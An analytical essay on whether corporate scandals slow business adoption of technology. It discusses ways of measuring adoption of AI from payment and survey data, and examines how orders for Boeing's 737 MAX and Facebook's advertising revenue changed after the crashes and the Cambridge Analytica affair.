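# Do scandals at technology companies slow business adoption?

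## What counts as slower adoption, and how can it be measured?

New technologies spread gradually among the businesses that might use them, a process economists call diffusion. Price and usefulness affect its speed, and a scandal at a leading supplier might too. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019. In 2018 newspapers revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and reinstated him within days. In 2026 Anthropic fell out with the US Department of Defense over military uses of its AI models. Episodes like these usually bring warnings that customers will leave. Whether they do matters to people who forecast the spread of AI and to those who rely on buyers to punish careless suppliers.

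Enterprise adoption means organizations, rather than individuals, paying for a technology or using it regularly. A scandal slows adoption if fewer organizations buy the technology, or if they buy less of it, than they would have without the scandal. Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, which statisticians call the counterfactual, and most of the difficulty is in estimating it.

### Scandals, safety failures and outages

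A governance scandal is a public failure in a company's leadership or control, such as a board crisis, a concealed risk or the misuse of data. A safety failure occurs when a product injures people or puts them in danger. An outage is a period when a service stops working for customers, and may or may not reveal a failure of governance.

One event can fall under several of these headings. The 737 MAX crashes were safety failures first, and they became a governance scandal when investigators found that Boeing had misled the regulator about the flight-control software involved. OpenAI's board crisis was a governance scandal with no product failure behind it. A crash changes buyers' estimate of the product, and an outage costs them money that day. A boardroom dispute changes only what they expect of the supplier later, so its effect on purchases is presumably weaker and slower.

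Regulators can also slow adoption. When aviation authorities grounded the 737 MAX, no airline could fly it, whatever its managers thought of Boeing. A fall in deliveries during the grounding is therefore weak evidence of what customers would have chosen.

### Which customers, and which purchases

A scandal can have a vendor effect, which is a change in how many customers buy from the company at fault, and a category effect, which is a change in how many buy the technology from anyone. A law firm that switches from OpenAI to Google adds only to the vendor effect, while one that puts off buying AI for a year adds to both.

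Many firms do neither, because they practise multi-vendor buying, which means paying two or more rival suppliers at once for the same kind of product. Ramp, a company that sells corporate cards and expense software, publishes a monthly index of its customers' payments for AI. In September 2026, 55.9% of its firms paid for AI, 43.8% paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, so at least 28.5% of the firms, about half of the AI buyers, must have paid both. Such a firm can move most of its budget from one supplier to the other without closing an account.

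The adoption rate counts every firm that pays for AI equally, which is one reason to measure the amount spent separately. Among Ramp's AI buyers in September, the median firm spent $15.70 per employee per month, while the top 1% spent a median of $9,567.53. If a top spender cut its budget to the median firm's level, the adoption rate would not change.

Spending figures can mislead in the opposite direction, because median spending can fall as more firms adopt a technology. JPMorganChase's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026) tracks the payments of 4.6 million small US firms. Median monthly spending on AI fell from about $80 in 2022 to about $30 in 2025 because many new customers bought subscriptions of $20 or $30. Firms that had started in 2019 raised their spending over the period, from roughly $50 to $90.

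A scandal should also affect new sales before existing contracts. A firm three months into a twelve-month contract keeps paying whatever its managers think of the news. Even at renewal, it faces a switching cost, which is everything it must spend or lose to move to another vendor. New customers face no such cost. Software companies, however, tend to advertise net retention, which excludes new customers. It is this year's recurring revenue from last year's customers divided by their recurring revenue last year, so it includes any growth in their spending. Gross retention is only the share of last year's recurring revenue that remains after cancellations and reductions.

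Suppose last year's customers paid a vendor $100 million, and this year some of them cancel $8 million of that while others add $20 million. Gross retention, which excludes the additions, is 92%, and net retention, which includes them, is 112%. If a scandal doubles the cancellations, gross retention drops to 84%, but net retention is still 104%, which looks healthy. An aircraft maker's backlog of signed but undelivered orders can hide a slowdown in a similar way, because it can keep a factory busy for years after new orders stop.

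### Estimating what would have happened

The most common method is to compare sales before and after the scandal, but this is nearly useless for a growing technology. If adoption was rising by one point a month and the scandal cuts that to half a point, adoption is still higher afterwards, so the scandal seems to have had no effect. In Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?*, for example, Anthropic's share of Ramp's firms kept rising after the Defense Department named Anthropic a security risk, and Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, concluded that businesses "shrugged it off". That may be true, but the share was already climbing steeply, and nobody knows how fast it would have climbed without the designation.

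Seasonal drops in spending can also look like the effect of a scandal. *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports that Ramp has seen AI spending decline around November and December, so a supplier whose crisis falls in November may see a dip that would have come anyway.

Researchers have better methods, and each builds the counterfactual from different material.

In an **event study**, a method from finance, the analyst uses data from before an event to estimate how a company's shares normally move with the market: expected return = a + b × market return. The analyst then attributes the "abnormal" return, which is the gap between the actual and expected returns in the days around the event, to the news. The same method works for orders or sign-ups if there is a benchmark that the event did not affect.

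An **interrupted time series** fits a line to the company's adoption in the months before the scandal, extends it, and measures how far the later months depart from it. Adoption at month t is modeled as a + b·t + c·D + d·(t − T)·D, where T is the month of the scandal and D is 0 before it and 1 after. The coefficient c measures a sudden drop, and d measures a change in the rate of growth. This method assumes that the earlier trend would have continued without the scandal, so the effect of a rival's product launch in the same month could be mistaken for the effect of the scandal.

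**Difference-in-differences** compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one over the same period, assuming the two would otherwise have moved in parallel. This removes seasonal changes and market-wide booms, since both groups share them. For a scandal, the natural comparison is a rival vendor, but the scandal usually affects the rival too. Suppose vendors A and B would each have gained one point of the market, and a scandal at A moves two points of customers to B. A ends down one point and B up three, so the method gives an effect of minus four, twice the two points A lost to B. If the scandal instead frightens buyers away from the technology altogether and each vendor loses one point, neither grows. The method then gives an effect of zero and misses the slowdown across the whole category.

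Estimating a scandal's effect on adoption across a whole product category requires a comparison group, such as other software that the same firms buy or a country that the news hardly reached. Few other products have grown the way AI has, so it is hard to believe that their adoption would have moved in parallel with AI's if the scandal hadn't happened.

### Share prices and stated intentions

Because of these problems, commentators often use share prices or customer surveys instead. These are available quickly but are weak substitutes for data on purchases.

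A share price reflects investors' guesses about all future profits. When it falls after a scandal, the fall includes expected fines, lawsuits, compensation and new regulation along with any lost customers, and these effects can't be cleanly separated. Share prices also move within days, while contracts take a year or more to come up for renewal. Private companies, such as OpenAI in 2023, have no daily share price to study.

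Surveys record what people intend, or what they want others to think they intend, which can differ from what they later do. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 32% of respondents at organizations using AI expected it to shrink their workforce within a year. In the next round, reported in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), 14% said this had happened. The same pattern held among the 552 people who answered in both years.

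Stated plans are sometimes close to what firms go on to do. Bonney and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that 18% of US firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, and that the firms' own expectations implied a rate of 22% within six months. By late July the rate was 21.8%, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running table of Census Bureau results from the consultancy Kent Applied. Plans may be more accurate when they are easier to carry out. Starting to use AI can take only a cheap subscription, whereas cutting staff is slow and painful. Leaving a supplier seems more like cutting staff, and a customer about to renegotiate a contract has a further reason to sound ready to leave.

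### Who the adoption figures cover

Public discussion of business AI adoption relies mainly on Ramp's payment data, the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, and McKinsey's annual survey. These sources give very different estimates.

| Source | Who it covers | What counts as adoption | Latest rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ramp | More than 85,000 US firms that use its cards or bill payment | A payment for an AI product that month | 55.9% (September 2026) |
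| US Census Bureau | A sample of 1.2 million US firms, with about 20,000 replies a round | Use in any business function in the past two weeks | 25.0% (two weeks to 1 November 2026) |
| McKinsey | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one business function | Nearly 90% (May–June 2026) |

The great advantage of Ramp's index is that it records purchases. Ramp uses merchant names and the line items on receipts and bills to tell AI vendors apart, and it updates the index every month. The weakness is the sample, which includes only firms that chose Ramp's expense software, and these lean toward technology. When it launched the index, Ramp (2025) acknowledged that its customers may be more likely than other firms to adopt AI.

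Ramp's sample overrepresents firms backed by venture capital or private equity. In March 2026, 80% of its venture-backed firms paid for AI, as did 64% of those with private-equity owners and 45% of the rest, for an overall rate of 50.4%. That overall rate implies that between 15% and 28% of the sample has such investors, far above the share among US employers.

Correcting for industry would not close the gap. In Ramp's sample, 49.9% of retailers paid for AI in September 2026, whereas the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put use in retail at around 14% in the spring. The gap is also not simply a difference between payment data and surveys. JPMorganChase also uses payment data, and only 17.7% of its small businesses (26.1% of those with employees) had ever paid for AI by the end of 2025, while Ramp's rate for December alone was 46.6%. The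 St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) summarizes Ramp's index as showing that more than half of "all businesses" pay for AI, but Ramp's sample cannot support that claim.

Ramp's index also misses free tools, employees' personal accounts and, as Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* points out, Google's Gemini models where they come free with Google's office software. A firm that cancels ChatGPT after a scandal and switches to the Gemini it already has would drop out of the index as if it had given up AI. Payments are also weak evidence of use, because a company may pay for a subscription its staff rarely open, as Benaich (2026) notes in *AI adoption in 2026*.

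The Census Bureau's survey is the best guide to US firms as a whole. The Bureau divides its 1.2 million firms into groups of 200,000 and questions each group every twelve weeks (Allen 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*). Every firm counts equally, and 95% of US firms have fewer than 50 employees, so the headline rate mostly describes small businesses. Bonney and colleagues found an adoption rate of 18%, which rises to 32% when firms are weighted by employment. About one respondent in ten does not know whether the firm uses AI. The main question doesn't cover which supplier a firm uses, so the survey can only provide evidence of category effects.

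The worst defect of the Census Bureau's survey for studying scandals is that its question keeps changing. Until the autumn of 2025 the Bureau asked about AI "in producing goods or services"; since November 2025 it has asked about any business function. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reports that this change alone raised the measured rate from about 10% to 17%. An executive order then changed the wording again, and since 19 October 2026 the Bureau has asked firms whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI (Willison, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, 2026). In the first round under the new wording the rate fell from 24.6% to 24.2%, and in the next it rose to 25.0%. If a scandal had broken that month, no one could have told whether the scandal or the new wording caused the drop.

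McKinsey surveys managers around the world and weights their answers by each country's share of global output. Of its respondents, 36% work at organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue. The firm also sells advice on AI. Nearly nine in ten respondents reported regular use of AI in both 2025 and 2026, so this measure has almost no room to rise and could hardly show growth slowing. The share who say their organization is scaling AI across the enterprise rose from 38% to 44% over the same year and has more room to grow. But an annual survey cannot date a change to a particular month.

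### How large a slowdown would show up?

Ramp's index is the most likely of the three to show an effect, so it makes a fair test. These are its overall adoption rates over seven months, as first published.

| Month | Firms paying for AI | Change (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | 44.8% | |
| November 2025 | 45.0% | +0.2 |
| December 2025 | 46.6% | +1.6 |
| January 2026 | 46.8% | +0.2 |
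| February 2026 | 47.6% | +0.8 |
| March 2026 | 50.4% | +2.8 |
| April 2026 | 50.6% | +0.2 |

The October, January and February figures come from Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic*, *Anthropic's breakout month* and *How did Anthropic do it?* The December figure comes from Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*. The April figure comes from *Latest Ramp AI Index*, a post on an investment professionals' forum that quotes a newsletter.

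The average monthly change is 0.97 points and the standard deviation, the typical distance from that average, is 1.05, so the noise is about as large as the growth. If a scandal halved the growth to 0.48 points a month, an analyst who wanted an 80% chance of detecting this (80% "power") and accepted a 5% risk of a false alarm would need ((1.96 + 0.84) × 1.05 ÷ 0.48)², or about 37, months of data after the scandal. Testing only for a fall, and not for a change in either direction, reduces this to 29 months. Leaving out the exceptional March figure reduces both the noise and the growth, and the analyst would still need 33 months.

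This calculation assumes that each month's surprise is independent and lasts, as when a firm signs up in March and is still paying in April. Less than a year of data would be enough if the surprises were only temporary deviations from a straight trend, but the trend isn't straight. Ramp's adoption rate rose by about two percentage points a month between March and July 2025, by half a point a month from then until October, and by one point a month over the next half-year. Growth can ordinarily fall by three quarters and then double. A good comparison group would help, but adding more firms to the sample would not help much, because with 85,000 firms the sampling error is already only about 0.2 points.

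Revisions also complicate measurement. The overall rate looks fairly solid for September 2025, the one point where two versions can be compared: the October 2025 post implies 43.9% and the current index implies 43.8%. In the current index, the rate rose 12.1 points over the following year, or about one point a month, in line with the table.

Other figures have changed a good deal. In June 2026 Ramp changed its method to capture more enterprise spending. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) had put OpenAI's April share at 32.3%, but the new figures in Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* imply 39.6%. The table stops in April because joining the old series to the new one would show a seven-point rise that never happened. Ramp also began counting Google's customers more fully in November 2025, within the period the table covers.

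Some reported declines have shrunk or disappeared after revision. Kharazian (2025), in *Business AI adoption grew 2% in July*, explained that a half-point fall in adoption the month before had shrunk once Ramp updated its model. In 2026, Ramp reported that monthly spending per employee among its top 1% of firms had dropped 9.7% in August, to $7,205. The index now puts August at $8,568, above the July figure from which it had supposedly fallen. A scandal in either month could have been blamed for a decline that was later revised down or away.

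Even with perfect data, a chart without a dip is poor evidence that a scandal did no harm. If a scandal halved growth for six months, adoption would end that period 2.9 percentage points lower than it would have been otherwise, a gap equivalent to about 2,500 of Ramp's 85,000 firms. An analyst with figures for those six months and the six before would have roughly a one in eight chance of finding a statistically significant change.

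## Did the 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing its airline customers?

Boeing announced the 737 MAX, a more fuel-efficient version of its short-haul jet, in 2011, a year after its rival Airbus launched the A320neo. By the end of 2017, airlines and leasing companies had ordered almost 4,400 of the jets, according to *Capacity Disruptions and Pricing* (Divakaruni and Navarro, 2025).

The MAX's new engines had to sit further forward and higher on the wing than the old ones, which made the aircraft less stable. Boeing compensated with software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without pilot input. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the wing's angle to the oncoming air, so one faulty reading could force a sound aircraft into a dive. Boeing left the system out of the pilots' handbook. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator,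 relied heavily on Boeing's own test flights when it certified the MAX, and missed the flaw.

A Lion Air MAX crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft within days of the second crash. The FAA was among the last to act, on 13 March, and lifted its ban in November 2020. Airlines resumed MAX flights that December, and Europe and Canada recertified the aircraft in January 2021.

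In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. Nobody died. Investigators found that the bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing, and the FAA limited how many MAX jets Boeing could build each month.

### Orders and deliveries since 2018

The table gives net orders, which are new orders minus cancellations and conversions (switches from one model to another).

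| Year | Boeing net orders | Airbus net orders | Boeing deliveries | Airbus deliveries | Boeing backlog | Airbus backlog |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | 893 | 747 | 806 | 800 | 5,951 | 7,577 |
| 2019 | 54 | 768 | 380 | 863 | 5,625 | 7,482 |
| 2020 | −471 | 268 | 157 | 566 | 4,997 | 7,184 |
| 2021 | 479 | 507 | 340 | 611 | 5,136 | 7,080 |
| 2022 | 774 | 820 | 480 | 661 | 5,430 | 7,239 |
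| 2023 | 1,314 | 2,094 | 528 | 735 | 6,216 | 8,598 |
| 2024 | 377 | 826 | 348 | 766 | 6,245 | 8,658 |
| 2025 | 1,075 | 889 | 600 | 793 | 6,720 | 8,754 |
| 2026, to October | 783 | 1,305 | 524 | 621 | 6,979 | 9,438 |

Orders and deliveries up to 2024 are the manufacturers' year-end totals. The 2025 figures come from Airbus (2026) and, for Boeing, from a Reuters report quoted in AIAA's *Boeing Delivers 600 Jets in 2025, Marking Strongest Year Since 2018* (2026). Boeing's 2026 orders are the sum of 618 for the first nine months, from Orient Aviation's *Boeing reports 161 deliveries for three months to September 30* (2026), and 165 from Catchpole's *Boeing jet deliveries drop 14% in October* (2026). The 2026 Airbus figures are from Orient Aviation's *Airbus reports 74 deliveries for October* (2026). The end-2025 backlogs are reported figures, with Boeing's taken from Hürriyet Daily News' *Boeing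 reclaims top spot in annual orders over Airbus*. The other backlogs are calculated, using the fact that each year's backlog equals the previous year's plus net orders minus deliveries.

Boeing's 2025 net orders were 1,075 or 1,173, depending on whether an accounting adjustment is included. Many reports use the higher figure. Boeing took 1,175 new orders that year and lost 100 to cancellations, which leaves 1,075. The higher figure adds an adjustment under the US accounting standard ASC 606, which requires more than a signed contract before an order can count toward the backlog (Boeing, 2026). Boeing removes orders that fail the standard's criteria, even if the customer has not cancelled, and restores them if they later pass. In 2025 it restored 98 more orders than it removed.

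Airbus's 889 is new orders minus cancellations, so the comparable Boeing figure is 1,075. Boeing led in 2025 with or without the adjustment, but in a bad year the adjustment can turn a positive total negative. Boeing's 2019 total was 54 before the adjustment and minus 87 after it. The standard is also why Boeing had 6,720 unfilled orders at the end of 2025 but an official backlog of 6,130.

### What airlines did while the MAX was grounded

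In 2019 airlines nearly stopped ordering the MAX but kept most of the orders they had already placed. Boeing lost 183 MAX orders that year, about 4% of the more than 4,500 outstanding. Some of the losses were due to airline bankruptcies and do not reflect customers' opinion of the aircraft. India's Jet Airways, a large MAX customer, stopped flying in April 2019. In November, eight months into the grounding, Fortune reported that customers had cancelled or swapped few MAX orders.

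Boeing found it much harder to win new orders. In June 2019 IAG, the owner of British Airways, said it intended to buy 200 MAX jets, but this did not count as an order. At the Dubai Airshow in November, Boeing finally won firm orders for 30 jets, 10 from the Turkish airline SunExpress and 20 from a customer it did not name.

Boeing's net orders fell by 839 from 2018 to 2019 while Airbus's rose by 21, so a difference-in-differences comparison gives a gap of 860 aircraft. That gap double-counts any order that a customer moved from Boeing to Airbus. Airbus's gross orders rose by about 300, but cancellations, including some for its A380 superjumbo, offset most of that increase. The comparison also cannot separate distrust of Boeing from ordinary caution, because even an airline that trusted Boeing completely had reason not to order a grounded aircraft with no date for its return.

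The pandemic explains much of the fall in Boeing's orders in 2020. Boeing's net orders fell by 525 between 2019 and 2020 and Airbus's fell by 500, so the same method yields an estimate of almost no additional harm to Boeing that year. This understates the harm, because Airbus mostly lost new orders. Its customers cancelled only 115 existing orders, while Boeing's cancelled or converted 655.

Aircraft contracts usually let a customer cancel without penalty once delivery is more than a year late. By the spring of 2020, the MAX had been grounded for a year and few people were flying because of the pandemic. An airline short of cash could get out of a MAX order more cheaply than an Airbus one, whatever it thought of Boeing's engineering. Boeing lost orders because of the crashes, but mainly because the delays let airlines cancel without penalty when they most wanted to cut spending.

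Divakaruni and Navarro cite an estimate that Boeing lost 1,200 MAX orders, worth up to $60 billion, on top of $21 billion in fines, compensation and legal fees. The 1,200 probably includes orders that Boeing stopped counting under the accounting standard, since customers cancelled fewer than 1,200 outright.

### What the grounding cost the airlines

Airlines also had a financial reason to want the MAX back. Divakaruni and Navarro measured it on US domestic routes, where Southwest, American and United flew the aircraft. They used difference-in-differences with a graded measure of exposure: the share of an airline's flight hours on a route that the MAX had flown in the same quarter of 2018. A route with no MAX flights scores 0 and an all-MAX route scores 1. In simplified form, their model is

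fare = β₁ × exposure + β₂ × exposure × (1 after the grounding, 0 before) + controls + airline-by-quarter effects.

The coefficient β₂ is the extra fare rise on a route that had depended entirely on the MAX. With airline-by-quarter effects, the model mostly compares a route with the same airline's other routes in the same quarter, so a general rise in Southwest's fares would not affect β₂. The controls include distance and whether the route used the airline's hub. Fares came from a government sample of 10% of domestic tickets, and flight hours from receivers that track aircraft by radio. The study covered 11 airlines in 2018 and 2019, before the pandemic.

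Southwest's fares rose by about $41 on a route that had been all MAX. Its typical MAX route used the aircraft for only 10% of flight hours, so the average rise was $4.12, or 1.7%. Southwest replaced the MAX with older 737s, which burn about 32% more fuel per seat. The extra fuel added $8.20 per passenger on an all-MAX route and roughly $0.80 on a typical one, about a fifth of the fare increase, so fuel alone cannot account for the rise.

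Divakaruni and Navarro attribute the difference to scarce capacity. Southwest flew only 737s and had few idle ones, so each remaining aircraft became more valuable and the airline raised its prices. American and United had spare aircraft of other models, and their average fares showed no clear increase.

Adding a comparison with rival airlines on the same route lowers Southwest's all-MAX figure from $41 to about $20, partly because rivals raised their fares too. The lower figure is still more than twice the extra fuel cost. Fare increases were largest in the first quarter after the grounding and roughly halved afterwards.

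An airline that flies a single type of plane saves money on pilot training and maintenance, but it faces extremely high switching costs if it leaves the manufacturer. The grounding hurt Southwest, which has such a fleet, more than any other US airline, and it was probably the one least able to leave Boeing. Southwest was still taking new MAX jets in June 2026, when Boeing delivered five to it and seven to United.

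### Deliveries measure regulators and factories

In 2018 Boeing delivered 806 aircraft and Airbus delivered 800. From 2019 to October 2026 Boeing delivered 3,357 and Airbus 5,616. For most of this period, customers were waiting for aircraft that Boeing could not deliver.

The grounding limited MAX deliveries in 2019 and 2020. After the door-plug blowout, the FAA capped production at 38 MAX jets a month and raised the cap to 42 only in October 2025, Manufacturing Dive reported. A rate of 38 a month allows 456 a year, and Boeing delivered 440 MAX jets in 2025. Deliveries can differ from production because a manufacturer may store finished aircraft, but the closeness of the two numbers suggests that the cap limited deliveries more than demand did. A strike also cut production in 2024, when Boeing delivered only 348 aircraft of all types.

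By the autumn of 2026, production was limiting Boeing's 737 deliveries. Boeing delivered 32 MAX jets in October, Catchpole reported, and wing production was holding back the 737 line. Chief executive Kelly Ortberg had already said that Boeing would miss its target of about 500 deliveries of the 737 for the year.

Certification caused further delays. The smallest and largest versions, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, were not approved until the second half of 2026, according to CAPA's *Boeing books 300 commercial aircraft orders in 3Q2026*. The unnamed customer that ordered ten of each at Dubai in 2019 waited almost seven years before Boeing could deliver any.

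The regulator's cap was itself a consequence of Boeing's failures, so the lost deliveries are a real cost of the scandal.

### Why orders came back

Orders are the better guide to airlines' choices, and Boeing's recovered quickly. It took 54% of the two manufacturers' combined net orders in 2018 and 49% across 2021 and 2022, the first two years after the MAX returned. Its share fell to 39% in 2023 and 31% in 2024, the year of the door-plug blowout, then rose to 55% in 2025 and was 38% in the first ten months of 2026.

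The blowout may not have caused the 2024 drop in Boeing's share, because a few large customers can change these shares a lot in any year. In October 2026, for example, one leasing company, Avolon, accounted for 140 of Boeing's 165 orders. Boeing's share had also dropped ten points in 2023, before the blowout.

Lower prices, rather than forgiveness, may explain the recovery. Scott Hamilton, an aviation consultant, told Fortune in 2019 that discounts had usually been as much as 60% of the list price before the grounding, and he guessed that Boeing had given SunExpress another 5% or 10%, perhaps more. SunExpress's ten aircraft had a list price of about $120 million each. If Hamilton meant percentage points, each jet would have cost $36 million to $42 million instead of $48 million, a price cut of between an eighth and a quarter. Order counts don't show this loss to Boeing because they don't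 distinguish customers who stayed for a discount from those who never considered leaving. Real prices are confidential, so Hamilton's guess is weak evidence of the discount's size, but it would be surprising if Boeing had sold a grounded aircraft at the old price.

Trade diplomacy helped Boeing win orders in 2025. Kamel (2026), in *Boeing beat Airbus for jet orders and hit seven-year delivery high*, notes that President Trump supported deals with foreign airlines from South Korea to Qatar, often during state visits. Some of those airlines would have bought from Boeing anyway, but outsiders can't tell how many. Airbus's return to a large lead in 2026 could mean the boost was temporary, but it could also be ordinary year-to-year variation.

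Commentators also point to Airbus's full order book. At its 2025 delivery rate, Airbus needed 11 years to clear its backlog, so an airline that gave up its place in Boeing's queue would have faced a long wait. This is a good explanation of why existing customers stayed, but it is less convincing for new orders, because Boeing's backlog was also worth about 11 years of deliveries. The wait at Airbus was already more than nine years in 2018, before the crashes.

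Many customers buy from both Boeing and Airbus. Avolon ordered 140 MAX jets and 75 Airbus A320neos in the same month. In September 2026, Lufthansa ordered 20 MAX jets and Turkish Airlines ordered 100. Ethiopian Airlines, which lost 157 passengers and crew in the second crash, was also a Boeing customer that quarter.

Boeing's cancellations are also now at an ordinary level. Its customers cancelled 100 orders in 2025, while Airbus's cancelled 111. In 2026, Boeing had lost 45 orders to cancellations and conversions by the end of October, while Airbus had lost 71 to cancellations.

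The crashes may still have done lasting harm to sales. From 2019 to 2024 Boeing won 2,527 net orders and Airbus 5,283, and the gap between their backlogs grew from about 1,600 aircraft at the end of 2018 to about 2,500 in October 2026. The gap would probably have widened somewhat anyway, because the A320neo was already outselling the MAX before the crashes. Still, Boeing's worst years for orders were 2019 and 2020, when airlines could not use the MAX, and its share of orders was nearly back to normal as soon as they could.

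### Passengers who said they would not fly

Airlines would have had a stronger reason to leave Boeing if passengers had refused to fly on the MAX, and many passengers said in surveys that they would refuse. Atmosphere Research, a travel consultancy, surveyed 2,000 US airline passengers in the spring of 2019. *Many Consumers Don't Want to Fly the 737 Max When it Returns* (D'Ambrosio) reported that a quarter of leisure travelers and a fifth of business travelers definitely intended to avoid the plane. Almost half said they would pay $80 more per round trip for a nonstop flight on another aircraft.

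The investment bank Barclays surveyed 1,765 fliers at about the same time. Gregg reported in *Some fliers plan to avoid Boeing 737 Max for a year* that 44% said they would wait a year or more before flying on a MAX. Barclays lowered its rating of Boeing's shares and predicted that airlines would take about 200 fewer of the jets over 2019 and 2020. The grounding lasted so long that nobody could test that forecast.

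Travelers were still largely willing to fly on the 737 MAX when it returned to service. In December 2020, 57% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll said they were not likely to fly on one, according to Skift, a travel news site. But when American Airlines restarted MAX flights between Miami and New York on 29 December, 13 of the 14 flights in the first week were more than 90% full. The airline told passengers which aircraft they would be on and let them change flights for free, and it said it saw no sign in its data that customers were avoiding the plane.

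That is a weak test, since the week included the New Year holiday and the first flights attracted aviation enthusiasts. Full flights can also hide some reluctance, because airlines' pricing software lowers fares on flights that sell slowly. But Henry Harteveldt, whose company ran the Atmosphere survey, told Skift that far fewer people would avoid the MAX than claimed they would.

Zhang's MIT master's thesis, *A statistical analysis of the potential impact of Boeing 737 MAX crashes* (May 2020), examined whether travelers avoided the aircraft on two American Airlines and Air Canada routes. It found no statistically significant evidence of avoidance in bookings on the affected flights, total daily bookings or each flight's share of bookings. The MAX was still grounded at the time, so the thesis cannot show how travelers treated the aircraft after its return. Moderate avoidance could also easily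 go unnoticed in a sample of two routes.

Earlier crashes give better evidence. Arnold Barnett, the MIT statistician who supervised the thesis, had reviewed them in INFORMS's *When Boeing's 737 MAX Returns to the Skies* (2020). In 1979 an American Airlines DC-10, a wide-body jet made by McDonnell Douglas, crashed in Chicago and killed all 271 people on board, and the authorities grounded the model for more than a month. Within six months, passenger data contained no evidence that US travelers were avoiding the DC-10. The effect of a second DC-10 crash, in Iowa in July 1989, had also practically disappeared by the end of that year.

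Barnett also described a survey that proved a very poor guide to what travelers would do. After security staff dragged a passenger off a United flight in 2017, 44% of people who knew of the incident said they would pay 30% more and change planes to avoid the airline, but United's traffic and profits rose.

Barnett also found evidence that accidents and attacks can reduce demand for flights. Southwest estimated that it lost $100 million in revenue after an engine failure killed one passenger in 2018, and US air traffic was still 9% lower a year after the September 2001 attacks. Barnett argued that in those cases travelers could fear a repeat at any time, whereas regulators would let the MAX fly only after experts agreed on a fix. He predicted that the MAX would soon fly full.

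Harteveldt, who worked in advertising at the airline TWA in the mid-1980s, recalled that its market research still found some resistance to the DC-10 years after the Chicago crash. TWA used this to win passengers by promoting its own Lockheed L-1011s, even though doubts about the DC-10 had become too small to show up in national traffic figures.

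## Did advertisers and users leave Facebook after Cambridge Analytica?

In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University, ran a personality quiz on Facebook that about 300,000 people installed. Facebook then let apps collect data on their users' friends as well as the users themselves, so the quiz gathered data on up to 87 million people. Kogan passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, which built profiles of American voters and later worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Facebook learned of the transfer in 2015 but did not tell the people affected. On 17 March 2018 the Observer and the New York Times published the story, initially estimating that 50 million people were affected. A #DeleteFacebook campaign followed, and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, apologized and testified to Congress.

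### Customers who could leave in an afternoon

Facebook's users pay nothing, so its business customers are advertisers, who supplied 98.6% of its revenue in the first quarter of 2018. They make a much smaller commitment than an airline that orders jets or a firm that installs software. An advertiser sets a budget, bids in an automated auction to show ads to chosen groups of people, and can stop the same day. Facebook warned investors in its *Annual Report on Form 10-K* for 2019 that advertisers had made no long-term commitments to it.

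Advertisers can leave Facebook easily, so any departures should appear in revenue within weeks, but they can return just as easily. Facebook sells ad space by auction, so when one bidder drops out, the next-highest bidder takes the space at a somewhat lower price, and Facebook loses only the difference.

Advertisers also had little reason to be angry, because the scandal did not harm them. Pam Aungst, who runs a US marketing agency, said in DW's *Shall I stay or shall I go now?* (2018) that "users are the ones that are mad at Facebook, not the advertisers." She worried that stricter privacy settings would make ads harder to target. Daniel Kostyra, who advised companies such as Nestlé on their Facebook campaigns, said his clients had asked for his opinion but had not changed their spending. Procter & Gamble had already cut its Facebook spending in 2017, mostly because it doubted that online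 campaigns worked.

### Revenue and daily users, 2017 to 2019

Facebook (2018) reported revenue of $11.97 billion for the first quarter of 2018, up 49% from a year earlier. This is weak evidence that advertisers stayed, because the scandal broke two weeks before the quarter ended, so later quarters are a better test. The table uses the company's own results, and the user figures are daily averages for the last month of each quarter.

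| Quarter | Revenue ($ billion) | Growth on a year earlier | Daily users (billion) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q1 2017 | 8.03 | 49% | 1.28 |
| Q2 2017 | 9.32 | 45% | 1.32 |
| Q3 2017 | 10.33 | 47% | 1.37 |
| Q4 2017 | 12.97 | 47% | 1.40 |
| Q1 2018 | 11.97 | 49% | 1.45 |
| Q2 2018 | 13.23 | 42% | 1.47 |
| Q3 2018 | 13.73 | 33% | 1.49 |
| Q4 2018 | 16.91 | 30% | 1.52 |
| Q1 2019 | 15.08 | 26% | 1.56 |
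| Q2 2019 | 16.89 | 28% | 1.59 |
| Q3 2019 | 17.65 | 29% | 1.62 |
| Q4 2019 | 21.08 | 25% | 1.66 |

Facebook's revenue never fell below its level of a year earlier, and worldwide daily users rose in every quarter. Revenue growth did slow sharply, from 49% to 26% in a year. Part of the slowdown occurred because a steady dollar increase is a shrinking percentage of a growing total. Revenue was $3.9 billion higher than a year earlier in both the first quarter of 2018 and the third quarter of 2019. But the yearly increase had grown throughout 2017, from $2.7 billion to $4.2 billion, before leveling off in 2018.

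The worldwide user count could also hide losses in the countries where the scandal was biggest news, but Facebook (2019) gives figures by region. In the US and Canada, daily users stayed at 185 million through the first three quarters of 2018, almost the same as in late 2017, then rose slowly to 189 million by the third quarter of 2019. In Europe, daily users fell from 282 million to 278 million between the first and third quarters of 2018, then returned to 282 million by the end of the year.

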